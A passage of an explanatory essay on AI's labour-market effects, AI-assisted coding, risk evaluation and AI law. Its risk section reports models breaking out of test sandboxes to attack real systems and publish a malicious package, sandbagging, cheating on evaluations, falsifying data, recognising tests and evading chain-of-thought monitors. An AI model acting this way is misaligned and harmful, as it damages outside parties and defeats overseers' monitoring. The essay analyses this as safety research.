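Older workers showed no comparable gap. In customer service, one of the exposed occupations, their employment stayed fairly stable or grew, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). The gap among young workers came mostly from reduced hiring, since those in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than before. Firms seem to have adjusted hiring more than base pay.

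Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. When they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9, and the estimate became less certain. Education might be the real explanation, or AI might affect graduates more because they tend to do work that models are good at. The gap was also smaller in national surveys.

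The measure of exposure is another source of doubt. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five such measures. They differed most on the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Still, the pattern in the payroll data held up under several measures, and it was strongest in occupations where people use Claude to do the work for them. Where people mainly use it to help with their work, young workers' employment was flat or rising. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that difference.

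Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the codified knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures more easily than the tacit knowledge people gain from experience. This comes closest to a claim about how the models work, since they learn from written text. But payroll data can only show which jobs changed. Two models with the same price and error rate would have the same effect on hiring, even if one reasoned and the other retrieved its answers.

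SIEPR cites similar findings from US and British studies, in which hiring of young workers in exposed jobs began to weaken in 2022. ChatGPT came out only on 30 November that year, so any earlier decline must have another cause. In France, DG Trésor also sees signs of a slowdown in young people's employment, but says studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

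French firms say the main effects are still to come. Genre and Parpais (2026), of the Banque de France, surveyed about 7,000 firms early in the year. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, but only 31% of the users had seen productivity gains. Firms expect larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Layoff announcements are less reliable evidence because, DG Trésor warns, companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs they make for other reasons.

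### More code than finished software

Studies of programmers can attribute more to AI because they record when each person started using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, and the average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 per developer a month by April 2026.

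The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues whose use did not change in the same months, to separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at once, so AI may or may not have caused it. Developers also chose when to start, and two stricter methods gave smaller effects that were not statistically significant at the 5% level. The company had many new projects and did not limit AI spending, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry.

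In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied software releases as well as code writing, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. Using all three generations of AI tools raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but projects by 50% and software releases by only 30%. App stores had more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

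Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with equal weights, output Y depends on the amount of code X and of human effort H:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1 and code rises to 2.8 while human effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even with unlimited code, output could not exceed 1.26. Better models could raise this limit by writing code that needs less review or by doing more of the later work. The study cannot show whether human effort limits output because models lack some ability or because companies have been slow to reorganise.

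Review was one such bottleneck at the company He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 developers, 77.8% of whom reported having more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to review AI-written changes than other changes, though this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

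The company cut the cost of checking each change without knowing exactly how its rate of missed errors changed. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure misses bugs nobody has noticed yet. An automated reviewer may also miss the same kinds of mistakes that the coding model makes. If the coding model makes mistakes in 10% of changes and the reviewer misses 30% of those, 3% of all changes get through with mistakes. That figure rises to 8% if the reviewer misses 80% because it tends to make the same mistakes. A company could measure this by collecting bugs its coding model had produced, mixing them into ordinary changes, and comparing how many the automated and human reviewers catch.

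## Assessing the risks of a model

A company can test whether a model can break into its systems by letting it try, just as it can count the bugs in code the model writes. Such judgements need only measured performance. Predicting whether a model that behaved well in tests will behave well elsewhere is harder, because testers see only a few of the situations it will meet. Knowing how the model produces its behaviour helps with that prediction.

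### Tests for dangerous abilities

Developers and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test new models for dangerous abilities. A common cybersecurity test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model is given a fictional scenario and must retrieve a secret from a target machine. Testers normally leave out the finished product's safeguards to find out what the model could do without them.

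The results help determine how much protection a model needs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting its files and monitoring all its tool use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released under two names. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

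OpenAI's definition doesn't depend on how a model finds flaws, and there is no reason it should. An attack that works does the same damage whether the model reasoned its way to it or assembled it from old examples, and so does a message that persuades someone to hand over a password.

Unreliability is also less reassuring here than it is to an employer. An attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked and can ignore the failures. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

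1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

A model that relied on shortcuts would fail against systems where they didn't apply, but an attacker could pick other targets.

### The incidents of 2026

Incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026 showed that a model can be dangerous whether or not it can reason. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic added a fourth case in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

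All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them, which limited the damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts a separate incident, reported by AISI, in which the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose and it took unauthorised actions there.

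We can establish that these incidents happened without settling whether Claude reasons. They also suggest that poor reasoning can make a model more dangerous. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. An internal research model did stop its attack once it concluded that the target was real, but it continued the attack in most reruns.

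A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. Some harms require long plans, and a model that can't carry out long plans can't cause them. But this is a claim about performance, which developers can test without deciding what counts as reasoning. The argument is also less reassuring than it once was, since Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions in its run.

### Failed tests and false passes

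A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't bring it out. Elicitation means bringing out an ability through better prompts, tools, computing time or extra training. Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games depended heavily on the harness, which shows how much elicitation can matter.

Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If it does, their test will reveal it 80% of the time, and if it doesn't, the model will always fail. After a failed test, the chance that the model has the ability is still

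(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

If better elicitation reveals the ability 95% of the time, the figure falls to about 0.05. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when testers have worked harder to elicit it.

A model might also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could do this without its monitors detecting it. This doesn't show that Astra ever sandbags unprompted, but testers can no longer assume that they would notice if it did.

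A passing result can also mislead, because a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited a weakness in the task or its environment. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. When a model cheats, its score overstates the ability the test was meant to measure, though finding a weakness to exploit may itself be a worrying ability. To tell whether a model cheated, testers have to look at how it got its result.

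### Good behaviour in tests

Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026, to which more than 100 experts contributed, as saying that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. One reason is evaluation awareness, the ability of a model to tell a test from real use. If a model recognises a share a of its tests, then

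measured rate of misbehaviour = a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

If a model recognised 90% of its tests and never misbehaved in them, but misbehaved 1% of the time otherwise, its measured rate of misbehaviour would be 0.1%. Its rate in real use would be 1%, ten times as high, if it never mistook real use for a test.

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by having both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, while another model simulated the tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. Stated awareness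 therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but awareness that the models didn't write down might.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was more cautious about its own results. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Across Apollo's tests, Astra wrote in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on its reasoning effort, that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence either way. It had already argued in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that testers need to look inside models as well as at their behaviour.

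Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered, correctly, that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the test exaggerates the danger. But Mythos 5, while attacking real systems, also wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

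### Pursuing a goal or acting out a story

In some experiments, models have blackmailed a fictional employee or lied to a fictional manager about insider trading. Researchers call this scheming if the model is covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers don't want. But the models were trained on many stories about scheming, including by machines, so they may just be continuing a familiar kind of story.

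*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

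Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, think that research on scheming has similar flaws. Much of the evidence is anecdotal. In a famous case, GPT-4 told a worker on the site TaskRabbit that it was blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser. Many studies also lack a proper control condition. In one study of sandbagging, researchers told a model to give wrong answers and it did, which could just mean that models follow instructions.

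Their third criticism is that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, so an alarming cover story can influence their conclusions too much. Suppose a model has to recommend dessert A but is also given information that dessert B is better, and it goes back and forth between them. Summerfield and colleagues say this has the same structure as many experiments in which a model goes back and forth between finishing a task and letting someone shut it down, yet nobody would call the dessert case a threat to humanity.

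Finally, they object to saying that models "pretend" or are "willing" to do harm when the results don't justify those words. They compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, because we can learn little from the performance about what the actor wants or will do offstage.

They also answer objections they expect. One is that a single example is enough to reveal a worst case. They reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only a pattern can show which. They accept that chains of thought in which models discuss deception are suggestive, but do not accept that these can be taken literally. Another objection is that a model capable of scheming is a risk whatever its inclinations. They agree, but consider the risk smaller if the model is compliant, because then "you can tell them what to do".

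The 2026 incidents cast some doubt on that last answer. None of the original prompts said which systems were off limits, so Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with a reminder to leave other systems alone. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest item in its context, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

The actor comparison is also weak because an actor's props are harmless, while an agent's tools may be connected to real systems. An agent that is only playing a hacker can still do real damage. Whether models are imitating stories or pursuing goals matters more for predicting where the damage will occur. If they imitate stories, misbehaviour should cluster in situations that resemble those stories, and changing the cover story should remove it. If they pursue goals, they should try another route when one is blocked, whatever the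 cover story.

When Mythos 5 couldn't register an account on PyPI, it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and tried to find money to pay for one. When Anthropic strengthened the evidence that the system was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns either way. When it received an explicit message that the host was on the public internet, it always abandoned that route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

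In these incidents, the model was trying to complete the exercise Anthropic had set. The company found no sign that it had any further goal or had tried to hide what it had done, so the incidents are not examples of scheming. They are, however, evidence that a model can do serious harm by pursuing an ordinary task too single-mindedly.

Summerfield and colleagues say that deception requires a model to state something false while it keeps an accurate representation of the facts. Tools that read a model's activations can in principle test for this. For Mythos 5, they gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described its question as private (27% of answers, compared with 13%). Neither result is strong enough to show deception. In July, Anthropic explained the attacks by saying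 that Claude apparently believed its targets were part of the simulation. In September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims about beliefs from what the model wrote. *Lessons from a Chimp* had warned against inferring beliefs from a model's text in alarming claims about AI, and the inference was just as unsafe in Anthropic's reassuring claim.

Apollo ran a better control by repeating its data-labelling task 20,000 times with a prompt that explained the harm inaccurate data would cause. Astra falsified nothing, whereas at the earlier rate of 0.17% it would have falsified data about 34 times. The explanation made a difference, so the earlier falsifications were not just random slips, though Astra may have taken the longer prompt as another sign of a test. Testing models with the blackmail scenarios has become harder. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's decision not to publish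 full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model so often recognised those scenarios as tests.

### Chains of thought as evidence of safety

Developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it acts. The monitor, usually another model, flags signs of intended misbehaviour so that someone can block or review the action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, called such monitoring a rare opportunity for safety.

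Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought might work. First, a model may write out its plans from habit, even when it doesn't need to. This has exposed real misbehaviour, but when the model doesn't need to write out its plans, a chain that shows no misbehaviour proves little. Second, on hard tasks the model needs the text, because a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through it. They added that people must be able to understand the text, which the network's design does not guarantee. They believed that models of the time met this condition because those models had learned to write from human language.

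The argument therefore applies to a harm only if causing it takes more reasoning than the model can do without writing it out. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable, based on this condition. A developer would have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without a chain of thought, and that any chain of thought it writes is either readable or translatable by another model. Google DeepMind's safety team describes a related measure, "opaque serial depth", in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026).

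OpenAI reports that Astra can complete a "greatly expanded" range of tasks without writing a chain of thought, compared with earlier models. AISI's tests suggest that its time horizon without one may have grown about tenfold. Its chains of thought are also shorter, sometimes empty, and less likely to contain incriminating information.

The model also has more control over its chains of thought. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the lack of such control as reassuring. OpenAI measures this control by giving models harmless instructions about the style of their chains, such as writing only in lowercase. GPT-5.5 complied in 1.7% of chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

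None of this refutes the argument from necessity. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text, and most of the gap in monitorability closed when Astra wrote longer chains. But the argument now applies to fewer tasks, and it may be less reliable even for those, because *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found monitoring failures in four open-weight models on tasks where the chain was needed for the answer.

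A readable chain of thought can also be wrong. When Anthropic tested new chain-of-thought monitors on transcripts of its incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on the model's false statement that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. OpenAI likewise found that monitors detected sabotage much better when they could see a model's actions.

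Recognising a test takes little reasoning, so a model need not write down that it has done so. Anthropic's investigators looked for this awareness inside Claude Mythos 5.2, using tools such as those that turn activations into English. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that a judging model connected internal signs of test awareness to a choice Claude made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say whether the awareness made Claude behave better or worse, or by how much. The readings may also be mistaken, since these tools sometimes invent details. Repeating the tests with the internal signs suppressed would help with both problems, and Anthropic reported experiments of this kind in its system card for the earlier Mythos Preview.

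OpenAI doesn't know why Astra became harder to monitor. It is fairly confident that it did not directly train the model on how its chains look, and that changes in architecture did not cause the model's greater control over them. OpenAI says that if the trend continues, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. TNW (2026) describes a public dispute over the release, with signatories of the 2025 position paper on both sides. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

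Training might reverse some of the loss. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for chains that carry information about what it does next. For each prompt, the model writes several chains and outputs. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the reward for a chain is

reward = log (probability of the output after its own chain / average probability of that output after all the chains)

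Suppose there are four chains, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the others. The average probability is 0.275, and the reward is log(0.8/0.275) ≈ 1.07. If the output were equally probable after every chain, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain wouldn't help a monitor predict the output any better than it could from the prompt alone.

The researchers first trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains, which lowered its monitorability on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale. Training with the new reward recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. No one has shown that the method works on a model like Astra, which can do a lot without a chain. The method also rewards a chain for predicting what the model will do, and a chain can do that without revealing why.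 For example, "I will recommend option B" predicts the recommendation perfectly, even if the model chose B because of a hint that the chain never mentions.

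## Laws that depend on how a system works

A legal duty has to depend on something a regulator or a court can establish. Most legal duties on AI depend on the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, what a model can do or what people use it for. A few provisions depend on how a system works, including the EU's definition of an AI system and the rules that entitle people to an explanation of an automated decision.

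### What "infers" means in the EU AI Act

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after its release, and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the ability to infer goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling".

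A company might argue that its language model doesn't reason, therefore doesn't infer, and therefore falls outside the Act. Boghossian's account of inference would support the second step, because he thinks a thinker infers only if it takes its premises to support its conclusion.

The argument would almost certainly fail. The recital says "or", so learning is enough, and a language model learns its parameters from data. The recital also describes inference as obtaining outputs and as the ability to derive models or algorithms from data, and neither requires a view about what supports what. If only responsible thinkers could infer, no machine would count as an AI system, and a court is very unlikely to read the definition in a way that makes it cover nothing.

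The European Commission published guidelines on the AI Act's definition of an AI system in February 2025. They aren't binding, since only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they show how the Commission reads it. Under the guidelines, inference happens both while developers build a system and while people use it. Their examples of machine learning include language models that learn to predict the next token. Sceptics often use the same description to argue that the models don't reason.

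The guidelines exclude some simple software, such as a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. They also exclude classical heuristics, such as a chess program that uses minimax, which looks ahead through possible moves and assumes the opponent will choose the best reply. Such a program works out consequences step by step, which many people would call reasoning, but it hasn't learned from data. An expert system that draws conclusions from rules encoded by specialists does count as AI. The legal boundary therefore doesn't follow any of the usual definitions of reasoning. It's unclear whether plain statistical methods such as regression count, so a lender has a much better chance of keeping a simple scoring formula outside the Act than of keeping a language model outside it.

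The Act would still apply to the developer of a large language model even if the developer won an argument about "infers". The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which it defines by their generality and competence at a wide range of tasks. Large generative models are a typical example, according to recital 99.

### Computing power, revenue and ability

The strictest of these rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold after considering factors such as benchmark results and the number of users.

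A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying DeepSeek-R1, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

R1 was among the best reasoning models of early 2025, but its training compute was only about a third of the EU threshold. Reinforcement learning added relatively little to that total. Training compute also excludes the computing time a model spends on its chain of thought.

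Three US states have similar laws. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and sets reporting rules (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster calls Illinois's SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

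| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | August 2025 (fines possible from August 2026) |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
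| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

None of these triggers depends on whether a model reasons. SB 53 uses the word "infer" to define an AI model, but the wording comes from the same OECD definition that the EU used, and a Californian court has no more reason than a European one to treat the word as a test of whether a model reasons.

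Process matters more in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Most kinds of incident require injury, death or a catastrophe, but one requires only that a model use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Mythos 5 break-in hurt nobody and showed no sign of concealment, so it apparently would not have counted. It might have counted if the model had misled its monitors on purpose. A developer may therefore have to decide whether a false statement was deception or a mistake before it knows whether it has to report the incident.

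SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has a similar complication. It includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. But theft requires intent, so a person who takes something by mistake hasn't stolen it. A court would have to ignore intent or find some equivalent of it in the model.

A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, seems to follow the states' approach. According to the *gaaia discussion draft section by section*, it would define terms including "large frontier developer", "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization".

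### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026) described it as unlikely to pass Congress in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill would pause work on models trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing such a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

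The ban on superintelligence itself would be permanent. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

Both definitions concern performance, but neither is easy to apply. Whether a model beats people in "most" domains depends on whether programming counts as one domain or many, and whether the model is compared with experts or average people. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold by covering systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains. The second definition is hard to apply because nobody can safely test directly whether a model could destroy humanity.

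The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, says this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, and a system with any one of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside a company. Penalties would reach 20 years in prison in some cases, and Reason points out that reckless violations could be crimes as well as intentional ones.

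One listed trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. A regulator could estimate the acceleration from the share f of the work that AI does and the number of times s by which it speeds up that share:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The bill sets no number for "greatly". If AI does half the work ten times as fast, research as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. If it does 80% of the work at that speed, research goes about 3.6 times as fast. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. According to Reason, people could debate whether a doubling is enough, but "automate" isn't qualified by "greatly", and the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate research. That reading would make current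 frontier models illegal. A defender of the bill could answer that Kirgis and colleagues' agents managed the engineering but did not produce acceptable research. The bill would have to specify how much of the research a system must do to count as automating it.

Two more traits are about performance. Testers can use companies' existing exercises to measure a model's capacity to hack into computers. They can measure "uplift" in the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by comparing how far people get on harmless stand-in tasks with and without the model.

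The capacity to deceive humans is harder to classify. If it means causing people to believe false things, a model that confidently invents a court case has it, and so does nearly every chatbot. Under Summerfield and colleagues' stricter definition, the model must also represent the truth internally. Testers would have to check this by reading its activations, and such readings were inconclusive for Mythos 5. Even the stricter definition is easy to meet, since a model that can bluff at poker when asked meets it.

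A system's capacity to modify its own functions comes closest to a trait defined by how the system works. A regulator could inspect whether a system has permission to change its parameters or start a training run. But GPT-6 Astra wrote programs during the ARC-AGI-3 games and then used them to play, which changed what the system could do without changing its network. If that counts, most coding agents have the trait. If only changes to parameters count, a legal model would become illegal when given access to its training software.

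Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI. According to Reason, the original bill uses that term once and never defines it.

### A refused loan

Other laws apply after a system has made a decision about someone. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a person subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but telling her how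 different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

Suppose a lender has a language model read loan applications and decide on them. It turns down an applicant and writes that her debts are too high for her income. The lender sends her this text as the explanation. The chain-of-thought experiments give good reason to doubt that such a text reflects what produced the decision, so the lender should check it. It can run the application 100 times in its original form and 100 times with each of several changes. The results might look like this:

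| Change to the application | Approvals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Debts removed | 11 |
| Income raised by a fifth | 15 |
| Different postcode | 74 |

Changing only her debts, the reason the model gave, made a difference of three approvals, which could easily be chance. Changing only her postcode made a difference of 66, which is too large to be chance. The model's explanation therefore doesn't describe the principles actually applied, and sending it would not meet the duty. The lender should also test changes in combination, because lower debts might matter only for someone with a higher income.

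The Court's words "actually applied" fit badly with the view that reasons only have to justify a decision, not describe what caused it. That view is reasonable for some duties to give reasons. A judge's written opinion has to show that the ruling follows from the law, and nobody checks whether the judge first reached it on a hunch. On the same view, if a loan applicant's debts really exceed the lender's limit, the model's text justifies the refusal whatever happened inside the network. But the applicant could then pay off her debts, apply again and get the same answer. A lender that wants debt to be the reason can write a rule that sets a limit and have the model explain how the rule applied.

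The lender could meet the duty without determining whether its model reasons, or even looking inside it. To follow the Court's suggestion about different data, the lender would need to explain how the result depends on the input, which it can find out by experiment.

If a loan officer makes the final decision, the applicant's rights depend on how much the officer relies on the model. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so applicants keep their rights when an officer merely approves what the model recommends. If the officer uses the output as one consideration among several, Article 86 of the AI Act is more relevant. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. An unfaithful explanation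 would fail this requirement too if it left out a factor as important as the postcode.

Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 86 probably covers no systems, and an applicant has to rely on the GDPR.

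US law has a similar effect through a simpler rule. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The rule applies to both loan officers and models. People also misreport their reasons, but a lender can't test a loan officer's explanation by rerunning the decision many times, as it can with a model.

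### Rules about mechanism

Emissions law provides a good argument for regulating how a system works. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that ran the full pollution controls only when it detected an emissions test. The cars passed but polluted far more on the road. The software was illegal because the law banned "defeat devices" as well as excessive emissions. A language model that recognises tests and behaves better in them poses much the same problem, and a law that depended only on test results would not catch it.

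But Volkswagen's engineers had written the software, so investigators could find it and show what it did. Nobody writes the corresponding part of a language model. Even Anthropic's researchers can trace only some of what Claude does, and outsiders have less access. A ban on models that behave differently under test would be hard to enforce, and an honest developer would struggle to prove that it had complied.

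In copyright cases, courts sometimes have to consider how a model works because the alleged infringement is inside it. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained unlawful copies of song lyrics, because they had memorised the words and could reproduce them in response to simple prompts. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found that Stability AI's image generator was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. Both were first-instance decisions about different systems under different laws, but each depended on what the model's parameters stored after training. The difference between memorising an example and learning from it can therefore decide a copyright case, though neither court had to define reasoning.

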